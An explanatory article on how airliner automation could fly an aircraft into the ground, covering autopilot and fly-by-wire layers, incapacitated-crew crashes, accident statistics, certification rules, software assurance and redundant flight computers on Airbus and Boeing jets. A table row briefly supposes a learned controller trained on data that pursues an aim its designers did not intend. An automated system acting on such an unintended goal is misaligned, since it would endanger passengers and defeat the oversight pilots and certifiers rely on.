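# Could an automated flight system fly an aircraft into the ground? How aviation guards against faulty, misused and rogue automation

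## The layers of automation on an airliner and who commands them

Aircraft automation is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that steer an aircraft, set its engine power and navigate it along a route while the pilots supervise. On a modern airliner, it does most of the flying from a few minutes after take-off until a few minutes before landing. It has flown aircraft into the ground. In the accidents on record, the cause was an instruction that somebody had entered, a fault in a sensor or computer, or a crew's misunderstanding of what the system was doing. No investigation has traced a crash to an intention of the machine. An airliner's autopilot, which moves the controls to hold a selected path, altitude, heading or speed, has no aim beyond the values set in it. The practical questions are therefore how a wrong value gets in and what can stop it from moving the control surfaces.

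### One descent, from the selector to the elevator

When an air traffic controller clears an airliner flying level at 10,000 feet to descend to 4,000, the pilot turns the altitude knob to 4,000 and chooses how the aircraft will get there. The controls are on a panel just below the windscreen, which Boeing calls the mode control panel and Airbus the flight control unit. The panel sends the automation a target and a mode, which is the rule the automation follows at that moment. The electronics check little more than that the number is within the knob's range. They have no terrain map, so they accept 4,000 feet even if the land ahead rises to 6,000. At this stage, the pilots provide the real check. Airline procedures have one pilot make the selection and the other confirm it, and both read the active mode from a row of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display.

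The flight management computer, which stores the route and gives the autopilot its targets, can also command the descent. The pilots enter the route before departure, and the computer adds the altitude and speed limits of the published arrival from its navigation database. It uses the route, these limits, the aircraft's weight and position, and the wind to calculate where the descent should begin. As the aircraft moves, the computer updates its target, which consists of a track over the ground, a height for each point along it, and a speed. The computer rejects a waypoint that isn't in its database and flags a gap in the route, but it accepts a valid waypoint in the wrong place. Until the final approach, both the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320 stop descending at the altitude the pilots have set on the selector panel, even if the stored path continues lower.

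The next layer is the autopilot. It takes in the target, the mode and measurements of airspeed, altitude, vertical speed and tilt, and many times a second it subtracts the measured value from the target. If the pilot has selected a descent of 1,500 feet per minute and the aircraft is descending at 1,000, the difference is 500 and the autopilot lowers the nose slightly. The correction shrinks as the difference does. Close to 4,000 feet, the autopilot changes mode without any action by the crew, first to capture the altitude and then to hold it. Its internal checks compare sensors and computing channels with one another and limit how steeply it can pitch or bank the aircraft. If a check fails badly enough, the autopilot disconnects and a warning sounds.

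Below the autopilot the two aircraft differ. On the 737, the autopilot drives an actuator that moves the same mechanical linkage as the pilot's control column, which is why the column moves by itself when the autopilot is flying. Cables and rods carry the motion back to hydraulic units that deflect the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. (Boeing calls the 737's autopilot computers "flight control computers", a confusing name, since the pilot's own pull on the column does not pass through them.)

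The A320 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, meaning that computers turn commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The autopilot sends a pitch demand to separate flight control computers, which also receive the pilot's sidestick inputs. These computers reduce the demand if it would exceed limits on the aircraft's attitude or loads, calculate the elevator angle and signal a hydraulic actuator to move the elevator. A sensor on the elevator reports its actual angle, and the computers correct any difference.

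The chain checks whether the command is valid, the sensors agree, the manoeuvre is flyable and the control surface has moved, but it does not compare the aircraft's path with the ground. Separate equipment does that, and on most airliners it can only warn the crew.

### Modes, thrust and envelope protection

An aircraft can descend to the same 4,000-foot target in several ways. In vertical speed mode the autopilot holds a set rate of descent in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode it holds a set slope. In the mode that Airbus calls open descent and Boeing calls level change, the engines go to idle, the elevator controls the airspeed, and the rate of descent is whatever results. In a managed descent the aircraft follows the path that the flight management computer has calculated.

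The mode therefore determines what a selected number means. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3-degree slope is a descent of about 740 feet per minute, while a selection of 3,000 feet per minute gives a slope of nearly 12 degrees. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believes the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in. The automatic mode changes near a selected altitude make this more likely, because the row of abbreviations changes without anyone touching the panel.

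The autothrottle, called autothrust on an Airbus, sets engine power, and what it does depends on the autopilot's mode. In vertical speed mode, the elevator holds the descent rate and the autothrottle holds the airspeed. In an open descent, the autothrottle leaves the engines at idle. If the engines stay at idle while the autopilot is holding a path, the autopilot keeps raising the nose and the aircraft slows. This increases the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large the wing stalls. The crew of a Boeing 737 can see the thrust levers move as the autothrottle changes the power, but on an Airbus A320 the levers stay still.

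Envelope protection is software that limits pitch, bank, speed or angle of attack. On an A320 with all systems working, the flight control computers stop the bank at 67 degrees and keep the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down. They also limit the load on the airframe and hold the angle of attack short of a stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. On Boeing's fly-by-wire 777, a pilot can exceed the limits by pulling or pushing harder. The 737 has no comparable system for its primary controls.

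There is decent evidence that these limits save lives, though it comes from Airbus, which has an interest in the result because its aircraft made 79 per cent of fly-by-wire flights in 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower on fly-by-wire jets than on the previous generation. The newer jets differ from the older ones in other ways too, and Airbus gives part of the credit for the long fall in accident rates to regulation, training and safety culture, but a drop of that size is hard to explain without the technology.

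Envelope protection cannot keep an aircraft away from terrain. A steady 3-degree descent towards a ridge breaks none of its limits. The protections also rely on sensors, and false readings can make the same software push the nose down against the pilot's commands.

### How a pilot takes over

On a 737, either pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control wheel or a bar on the selector panel. Using the electric trim switch on the wheel also disconnects it. The pilot can also overpower the autopilot. In most modes, a hard enough push or pull on the column makes it stop holding its pitch target and follow the pilot's inputs, which Boeing calls control wheel steering. The column is mechanically linked to the elevator controls, so the pilot can still move the elevator even if every autopilot computer fails.

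On an A320, the autopilot disconnect button is on the sidestick. While the autopilot flies, a lock holds the stick at neutral, and pushing the stick hard enough to overcome the lock also disconnects the autopilot. After disconnection, the flight control computers still convert the pilot's stick inputs into elevator commands, and the envelope limits still apply. The limits are removed only if those computers fail, are shut down or lose the data they depend on.

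Both designs let a pilot override the autopilot within a second or two, but only if the pilot is conscious and has noticed that something is wrong.

### Two flights without a conscious crew

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737-300 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Prague via Athens. The crew had not noticed that the cabin pressure control was set to manual, so the cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed. A warning horn sounded at about 12,000 feet, but the same horn also signals a wrong take-off setting, and the pilots misread it. They stopped answering the radio at around 28,900 feet, and lack of oxygen soon incapacitated them.

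The aircraft levelled off at 34,000 feet, the altitude controllers had cleared, and followed its stored route to Athens. It followed the start of the normal approach route, passed over the airport still at 34,000 feet, followed the route for an aborted landing and entered the published holding pattern, where it circled for more than an hour. The flight management computer held the route, but the autopilot could not begin a descent unless someone dialled in a lower altitude, and nobody had. A Greek fighter pilot who drew alongside saw the first officer slumped over the controls. The final descent followed when both engines ran out of fuel after the time in the hold, according to *Boeing 737-300*, a case summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration. A flight attendant had reached the cockpit shortly before the first engine stopped but could not regain control. All 121 people aboard died.

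The second flight shows the same thing on a smaller scale. On 4 June 2023, a Cessna Citation business jet with a single pilot and three passengers was climbing out of Tennessee towards Long Island. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the controller cleared the aircraft to 34,000 feet at 13:25, and the pilot read the number back. Three minutes later the controller changed the limit to 33,000 feet because of crossing traffic, and nobody replied. The Citation climbed through 33,000 feet and levelled off at 34,000. The new limit was given only by radio, and an autopilot of this kind cannot receive radio instructions.

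The jet then followed the waypoints of its flight plan, passed over its destination at 14:32 without descending, turned south-west and flew on for most of an hour. *Lack of oxygen likely caused 2023 air crash that prompted Washington, DC*, a Reuters report (Shepardson, 2025), describes how the military scrambled F-16 fighters after the jet entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Their pilots saw one person slumped in the cockpit. At 15:22 the aircraft spiralled down into a forest in Virginia, killing all four people aboard. It carried no flight data recorder, so the NTSB could say only that the autopilot was "likely" in control, based on the steady altitude and the match with the flight plan. The NTSB blames a loss of cabin pressure but could not establish why the pressure failed.

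The autopilot did not steer toward the ground in either case. It kept the aircraft clear of terrain for as long as it could hold altitude, and it would have held any other altitude just as steadily. Passing over the destination without descending would alarm any pilot, but the autopilot did not register this as an error because the difference between target and measurement stayed close to zero.

### How the industry counts flights into terrain

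Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is an accident in which a crew, or the automation it supervises, unintentionally flies an airworthy aircraft under control into ground, water or an obstacle. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team, a joint group of governments, industry and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), publishes categories for coding accidents. Its *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013) defines CFIT as a collision or near collision "without indication of loss of control". The document's notes exclude intentional flight into terrain and place suicides under security, with hijacking and sabotage. The 2015 Germanwings 9525 crash, in which the co-pilot used the autopilot to descend into the Alps, is therefore not a CFIT accident.

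The exclusion follows from the categories' purpose, which is to group events so that safety programmes can find a remedy. A louder warning can help a crew that does not know about a mountain, but it does not stop a pilot who has chosen to fly into it. Airbus leaves sabotage and suicide out of its statistics, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves out hostile acts and accidents of undetermined cause. The standard accident rates therefore provide almost no information about deliberate crashes, whoever or whatever is responsible.

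Unintended crashes are rare. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, reports 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, including one controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) that killed 48 people. IATA recorded no loss-of-control accident that year, but it attributes more than 37 per cent of fatal accidents over the past decade to loss of control and 16 per cent to CFIT.

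Other counts differ, mostly because they cover different aircraft. Boeing counts only larger jets and excludes those built in Russia or China. Its regional tables for 2016 to 2025 add up to 31 fatal accidents, including six from loss of control and one CFIT accident. That suggests that flight into terrain has become rare on big Western-built jets and persists mainly on other aircraft. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* also lists one CFIT accident in 2025, which accounted for more than a tenth of the year's deaths. But ICAO attributes nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control, which conflicts with IATA's count of zero. Either the two bodies classified an accident differently or ICAO's share refers to a longer period.

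None of these figures is a count of crashes caused by automation. Under the coding rules, a loss of control that results directly from a system failure is classified only as a system failure. Boeing therefore lists the second of the two 737 MAX crashes, in which software acted on a false sensor reading, as a system failure. That crash killed 157 people and is the only fatal accident Boeing lists for eastern and southern Africa. The NTSB recorded the defining event of the Citation flight as "unknown or undetermined".

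### Five routes to the ground

Sorting the dangers by where the error enters the chain of control is more useful for judging safeguards than sorting them by how the aircraft hits the ground. Of the examples below, only those of a wrong instruction and a false sensor reading ended in a crash.

| Route | Example | Layer where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instruction | Air Inter 148 (1992): the crew of an A320 near Strasbourg probably set a vertical speed where they meant a descent angle | Selector panel and mode |
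| False sensor | The 737 MAX accidents (2018 and 2019): software repeatedly pushed the nose down on one wrong angle-of-attack reading | Sensor data entering the computers |
| Faulty computation | Qantas 72 (2008): the computers of an A330 turned brief spikes in their data into nose-down commands; the aircraft landed with injured people aboard | Flight control computers |
| Tampering | False satellite navigation signals that shift an aircraft's calculated position; no known airliner crash | Position data entering the flight management computer |
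| A controller's own goal | No case on record; the scenario is a learned controller, software whose behaviour comes from training on data, that pursues an aim its designers did not intend | Whichever layer the controller occupies |

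## How certification limits the harm one failure can do

Before a new type of airliner can enter service, a regulator must approve its design, and the manufacturer must show what happens when its systems fail. In the United States, the central rule for large aeroplanes is 14 CFR 25.1309, a federal aviation regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a nearly identical rule, CS 25.1309. Both cover the autopilot, the flight management computer, the flight control computers and the sensors that feed them, so these rules are the main legal defence against a false sensor reading or a faulty computation.

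The current American wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September. Under it, each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It is extremely improbable if it is not expected to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of that type.

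The rule gives no figure for "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts the limit on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. This document is an advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule and has no legal force of its own.

A design has to pass both tests. Engineers must assume that any single component will fail on any flight, however good its record, and show that the aircraft survives. The only exception is a failure that any experienced person would agree would not occur, and the FAA does not let manufacturers use probability calculations to justify this exception. A "single failure" also includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, so two computers that lose power through the same cable count as one failure.

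### What changed in 2024

Parts of the 2024 rule only restore an earlier requirement or match existing practice. The ban on catastrophic single failures was dropped from the general rule by mistake in 1970, although manufacturers kept designing to it and separate rules still imposed it on flight controls. The old rule also put all serious but not catastrophic failures in one category, with a permitted probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 2024 rule splits that category into "major" and "hazardous", as manufacturers and EASA already did.

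The larger change concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the new rule, uses the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as its opening example. The aircraft took off with undetected contamination in a control valve in a thrust reverser, the device that redirects engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. When an aircraft already has a hidden fault like this, a single further failure is enough to cause an accident. Averaging over a whole fleet can hide this risk, because most aircraft have neither fault.

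The new rule sets extra conditions where just two failures could cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that further protection is impractical. If the hidden fault is present, the combined probability of the remaining failures that could then cause the catastrophe must be about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The probability that the hidden fault is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. A design cannot reach both limits, because multiplying them gives 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the overall target.

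An example in the FAA circular shows what these conditions add. A hidden fault arises at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present reaches 4 in 1,000 just before each check. The second failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours. The probability of both is 10⁻⁹ per flight, which passes the old test, but the design fails the new one because a 4 in 1,000 chance of the hidden fault is too high. Checking every 250 hours would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, which is low enough to pass.

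The rule also requires the aircraft's maintenance to include any inspections that the safety assessment depends on. The FAA points to Alaska Airlines 261, which crashed off California in 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after poor lubrication wore out the jackscrew that moved its horizontal stabiliser.

The rule may not make new airliners much safer. EASA adopted its latent-failure criteria in January 2020, and the FAA concluded that manufacturers would face little or no extra cost because they already complied with the European version. The two versions still differ in a few places, mostly in wording. The rule covers new designs and significant changes to old ones, so most airliners flying today were approved under earlier versions of it.

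### Sorting failures by severity

The procedure begins early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, then work out what would happen in each phase of flight if a function stopped or worked incorrectly, with and without a warning to the crew.

Suppose an imaginary fly-by-wire aircraft has two computers, either of which can control the elevator, and no mechanical backup. If one computer stops in cruise, a warning sounds, the other takes over and the crew has a little more to do. If both stop, the pilots cannot raise or lower the nose, and the condition is catastrophic. A computer that keeps working but sends a false nose-down command may be a nuisance at 35,000 feet and fatal at 100 feet during an automatic landing. When a failure matters only during landing, the FAA applies the probability limit to each landing and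 does not let the manufacturer average the risk over a long flight.

The answers place each failure condition in a class, and the class sets the permitted probability. The last column of the table converts the upper limit into expected events per year for a fleet of 6,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 18 million fleet hours annually.

| Class | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour | Expected events per year at the limit, for each condition |
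|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 18,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or much more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 180 |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 |

At the catastrophic limit, one particular failure condition would occur about once in 56 years. Airliner types stay in service for decades, and over 30 years the fleet would fly 540 million hours, with 0.54 expected events and a chance of about 40 per cent of at least one. For a very large fleet, then, a design can meet the numerical limit and still fall short of the rule's wording, which requires that the event not be expected in the life of the type. The FAA also accepts a calculated result up to three times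 the limit as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, but it insists that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. They concluded that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Checking this by adding up every hazard on the aircraft was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

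The figure of 100 failure conditions per aircraft was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. Even with 100, the example fleet would have 1.8 catastrophes a year from system failures. Boeing's regional tables count 31 fatal accidents from all causes in ten years, across a world fleet several times larger, so real systems must on the whole do much better than the limit. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a whole, but weaker evidence that any one calculation is accurate, since nobody can observe a rate of 10⁻⁹ directly.

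### Fault trees and shared causes

Once a condition has a class, engineers look for everything that could cause it. They use a failure modes and effects analysis to work out what each component's failure would do, and a fault tree to trace a bad outcome back to its possible causes. The tree for the imaginary aircraft has "loss of pitch control" at the top and an AND gate below it, which means that both computers must fail. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent events at an AND gate. At an OR gate, where any one event is enough, they add the probabilities if they are small.

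Suppose that each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and that both are working at the start of a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

This is still ten times too high for a catastrophic condition, and the risk per hour rises on longer flights. On a ten-hour flight, each computer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is about one in a million, which averages 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A third independent computer would cut the one-hour figure to 10⁻¹², far below the limit.

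Now suppose that 1 per cent of the failures have a cause that stops every computer at once, such as a shared power supply, a flooded equipment bay or the same mistake in each program. The tree needs an OR gate above the AND gate, with the shared cause as a second way to reach the top. For two computers the rate becomes:

(0.01 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The shared cause makes the aircraft about 100 times more likely to lose both computers. The example fleet would lose pitch control 18 times a year, compared with 0.18 if the computers failed independently. The third computer no longer helps, and adding more would not either, because the shared cause disables them all.

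To reach 10⁻⁹ with channels of this quality, no more than 1 failure in 100,000 could have a shared cause. Engineers could not measure that in a test programme, because they would need to collect 100,000 failures to expect one with a shared cause, which would take a billion hours of operation at this failure rate. They have to argue from the design itself that the channels fail independently.

The FAA circular divides that work into three studies, which together make up common-cause analysis:

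- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft compartment by compartment, looking for equipment that could damage its neighbours and for places where installation or maintenance could go wrong.
- Particular risk analysis takes an outside threat such as a bird strike, lightning, a burst tyre or a fire, and follows its effects across every system it could reach.
- Common mode analysis looks for errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that would undo the independence assumed in the fault tree.

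The circular's list of shared causes includes failed sensors that supply several systems, loss of electrical power and mistakes in requirements. A mistaken requirement is the hardest of these to find, because every channel can work as specified and still be wrong in the same way. Manufacturers can build channels with different hardware or software to reduce the risk, but this gives little protection if the channels all follow the same faulty specification.

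### Why software has no failure rate

Pumps wear out, and with enough of them in service, an engineer can estimate how often one will fail. Software doesn't wear out, and a program normally does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs from the same starting state, so whether a design error produces a wrong result depends on the situation. The chance of failure therefore depends on how often the aircraft meets the situations that expose the error. The developers don't know which situations those are, or they would have corrected the program.

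Testing cannot establish the number either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need about 3 billion hours of representative operation without a failure. One computer would take over 340,000 years to run that long, and the whole example fleet would take about 167. Any correction to the program would weaken the evidence already collected. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can list all the possible states of the system and its neighbouring systems.

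Regulators therefore judge software by how rigorously its developers worked, an approach called development assurance. The main standard is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. It has five levels, based on how severe the effects of a software failure could be: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

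The levels also differ in how thoroughly tests must exercise the program. For example, a program might raise the nose for landing if the height is below 50 feet and either of two autopilots is engaged. At level C, the tests must run every line of code, which one test could do here. At level B, they must also make the decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four. Engineers also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, to find any code that no requirement calls for.

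All this shows that the program meets its requirements, but software can meet every level A objective and still push the nose down at the wrong moment if the requirements call for it. The industry checks the requirements themselves at the aircraft and system level, following two standards from SAE International. ARP4754B covers the development process, including the checks that requirements are correct and complete, and ARP4761A describes the hazard assessments, fault trees and common-cause studies.

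ARP4754B also lets manufacturers replace some rigour with redundancy. Under certain conditions, they can protect against a catastrophic error with two independent parts developed to level B, where a single part would need level A. This protection also depends on how independent the parts are, which nobody can quantify.

DO-178C assigns no failure rate to its software levels, so a Level A rating does not mean that software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Analysts include software errors in the fault tree without a measured probability. This is probably the most honest option available, and the service record of airliner software supports it. But the calculated failure probability of a system that runs on software covers mainly its hardware, so it can look more complete than it is.

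### Missing hazards and wrong classes

A fault tree can calculate the probability of an outcome only if analysts have already identified that outcome. The FAA relies on "experienced engineering judgment" for a complete list of hazards and acknowledges several ways one can be missed. Examining every part of a modern microchip is not feasible, so engineers often analyse its functions instead and make cautious assumptions to allow for the uncertainty. An intermittent short circuit can corrupt a signal in a way that defeats its monitor. Several failures that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together, and engineers who assess one system at a time may miss the combination.

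The battery fire on a parked Boeing 787 in Boston in January 2013 led to criticism of how manufacturers justify their assumptions. The NTSB recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training, so that safety assessments of new technology would identify and justify every assumption and data source. It also asked for more caution in the analysis or the design. The FAA responded in the 2024 circular, which asks manufacturers that cannot validate an important assumption to build in extra caution or prove that their conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. This guidance helps less with assumptions that engineers never noticed they were making than with doubtful ones they have written down.

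A mistake in the severity class can do even more damage, because almost all the later requirements depend on it. If engineers class a catastrophic condition as "hazardous", the permitted probability rises a hundredfold, the explicit ban on single failures no longer applies, and the software may need to meet only level B.

Regulators and manufacturers disagree about the boundary between the hazardous and catastrophic classes. Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, told the FAA that any condition that could kill someone should count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would break with established practice and with EASA's definitions. The FAA had also proposed that a "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class should mean one, but dropped that definition after Airbus, Boeing and others objected, arguing that it is difficult to estimate whether a failure would kill one person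 or several. The circular still defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, while manufacturers may continue to interpret "small number" according to the size of the aircraft. The Canadian position is simpler and leaves less room for interpretation, but it would apply the strictest limit to many more failures.

The safety analysis does not cover deliberate acts. Boeing asked the FAA to make clear that safety assessments need not consider collisions, "intentional or not". The FAA replied that its definition of an external event already excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Separate standards, including DO-326 and DO-356, cover security. The exclusion makes sense because a person's decision has no failure rate to enter in a fault tree. It also means meeting the one-in-a-billion target does not show that an aircraft is protected against someone who wants it to crash.

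### Counting on the pilots

Many failures are survivable only if the crew notices them and responds correctly in time. Manufacturers may count on this response when they rate how severe a failure would be, which can lower the rating. For example, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down trim software, below catastrophic partly for this reason. Flight tests of autopilot faults have traditionally given the pilot only three seconds to react in cruise after recognising the problem, and one second on approach.

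To claim credit for the crew's action, a manufacturer must verify that the aircraft will give the warning and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It consults pilots and human factors specialists and, in complicated cases, may confirm the result in a simulator. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the FAA lets the analysis treat the action as "satisfactorily accomplished". The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so in practice the calculation assumes that the pilots always succeed.

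That assumption can matter more than anything else in the tree. Suppose a fault occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots corrected it. If pilots always corrected it, the fault might be classed as major, and the example fleet would have 180 cases a year without a crash. If they failed once in 100 times, there would be 1.8 crashes a year, 100 times the catastrophic limit. To stay within the limit, they could fail no more than once in 10,000 times, which would be hard to achieve with a fault they may never have seen before.

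The NTSB challenged the assumption in September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, when it found that FAA guidance did not adequately deal with how pilots respond to flight control failures. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once. A single failure can set off many warnings, and a pilot who would recognise one of them on its own in a simulator may take much longer to find the cause when there are many. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB recommended that safety assessments of all transport-category aircraft consider every alert and indication the crew might face.

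In 2020, the US Congress required manufacturers that make significant changes to an existing airliner type to assess failures using "realistic pilot response times". The FAA said in its 2022 proposal that its rules already called for an assessment of failures and the crew's corrective action for every change affecting aircraft systems. It said it was researching how pilots respond and might use the results to update its guidance.

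The 2024 circular partly addresses the criticism. The FAA now tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and recognises that the number of failures may affect how well pilots perform. If the crew may not respond as expected in the time available, the manufacturer must identify which tasks or systems to change. The FAA also says that crew action should not replace sound system design. But when Transport Canada asked it to include the pilot effort needed to control the aircraft in the severity classes, the FAA declined because the definitions already covered workload. The circular sets no standard response time, and it still allows manufacturers to assume that pilots will correct a recognisable fault with a manageable remedy.

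## Redundant flight control computers and the faults that get past them

A spare computer helps only if the aircraft can detect that the first one has gone wrong. This is easy when a computer stops, because its signal disappears. A computer that keeps running and sends a wrong elevator command is harder to catch, since the command looks like any other. Airliners deal with this by having several computers calculate the same command and comparing the results. Airbus and Boeing compare them in different ways, and faults have got past the comparison.

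### Airbus: one channel commands, the other checks

The A320 has five main flight control computers: two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, describe each as two independent computers placed side by side. One, the command channel, calculates where a control surface should be and drives the actuator that moves it. The other, the monitor channel, has its own processor, memory, power supply and program. It calculates the position in parallel and compares its result with the surface's actual position.

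If the two results differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, either channel can cut the computer off from the actuators, without any check on which result is right. Another computer, already running on standby, takes over almost at once, with at most a small jerk of the control surface.

The threshold and the delay are a compromise because the two channels never agree exactly. Sensors are slightly inaccurate, and the channels read them at slightly different moments. Healthy computers shut down if the limits are too tight, but a wrong command can move the elevator before the monitor reacts if they are too loose. Designers allow for the normal differences, then assess what the largest undetectable error would do to the aircraft's handling and structure. A monitor can also fail without any outward sign, so the computers test themselves whenever the aircraft powers up, normally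 at least once a day. The 2024 certification rule addresses this kind of hidden fault.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the order in which four computers take over pitch control on the larger A340-600. The first primary computer normally moves both elevators and the horizontal stabiliser. If it or one of its actuators fails, the second primary computer takes over, using different actuators and hydraulic supplies. The two secondary computers are next in line. Any one of the four can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety target, but Airbus added the fourth so that an airline could take off with one out of order.

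Losing sensors has a different effect from losing computers. Three air data and inertial reference units (ADIRUs) provide data such as airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. With all three working, the pilot has full envelope protection. With only one, the computers give warnings instead of enforcing limits. With none, they revert to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick directly. If every flight control computer on an A320 stops, the pilots can still move the horizontal stabiliser and the rudder through mechanical links.

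Airbus also designed the two types of computer differently, a precaution known as dissimilar redundancy. On the A320, separate teams designed and built the ELACs and SECs from different functional specifications, using different processors. The two channels in each type of computer also run different programs, so the aircraft carries four programs in all. The secondary computers have simpler software with fewer functions, which Traverse and colleagues consider more robust.

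Two incidents in their paper support the expense of using two types of computer. On one A320 flight, an air conditioning failure overheated and disabled both ELACs, because a batch of them contained a component that did not meet the specified temperature range. On an A340, a peculiar failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. The other type of computer kept working both times. The paper's three writers worked for Airbus and had reason to praise the design, but extra copies of the same computer cannot prevent shared failures like these. Keeping the two types different has also become harder, because there are now fewer suppliers of electronic components and two teams choosing parts independently could easily choose the same one. Airbus therefore has the teams agree on different parts.

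### The Boeing 777's nine lanes

The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three computing "lanes", a design often called triple-triple. All nine lanes calculate the same control commands at the same time. According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), one lane in each computer is the master and sends out the results, while all three compare their outputs. If one lane produces a wrong result, the other two mark it as failed. The computer can therefore identify the faulty lane and keep working, whereas an Airbus pair that disagrees has to withdraw. FlightGlobal, a trade news outlet, reports that a 777 computer can operate normally on two lanes.

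Each of the three computers also compares its own command for an actuator with the matching commands from the other two, and sends out the middle value. Four mainly analogue units, called actuator control electronics, convert the commands into signals that move the control surfaces.

Boeing built in enough redundancy for airlines to fly the 777 with parts of the system out of order. Bartley says the aircraft may carry passengers for ten days with two of the nine lanes failed, provided they are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer failed.

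The system has three modes. In normal mode, the pilots have every function, including envelope protection. That protection is lost in secondary mode, which follows certain combinations of failures, such as the loss of all air data. In direct mode, the actuator electronics bypass the primary computers and respond only to the pilots' controls. The aircraft enters direct mode automatically if all three computers fail. The pilots can also select it with a switch on the overhead panel, which guards against a computer fault that has not been detected. On an A320, the pilots can switch off the flight control computers individually, but no single switch bypasses them all.

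| What has failed | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| One flight control computer | Another takes over, with normal performance | The other two carry on, with no loss of function |
| Too many sensors to cross-check | Direct law, without envelope protection | Secondary mode, without envelope protection |
| All computers that run the full control laws | The SECs fly the aircraft with simpler laws | Direct mode through the actuator electronics |
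| All electrical control | Mechanical links to the stabiliser and rudder | Mechanical control of stabiliser trim and two spoiler panels |

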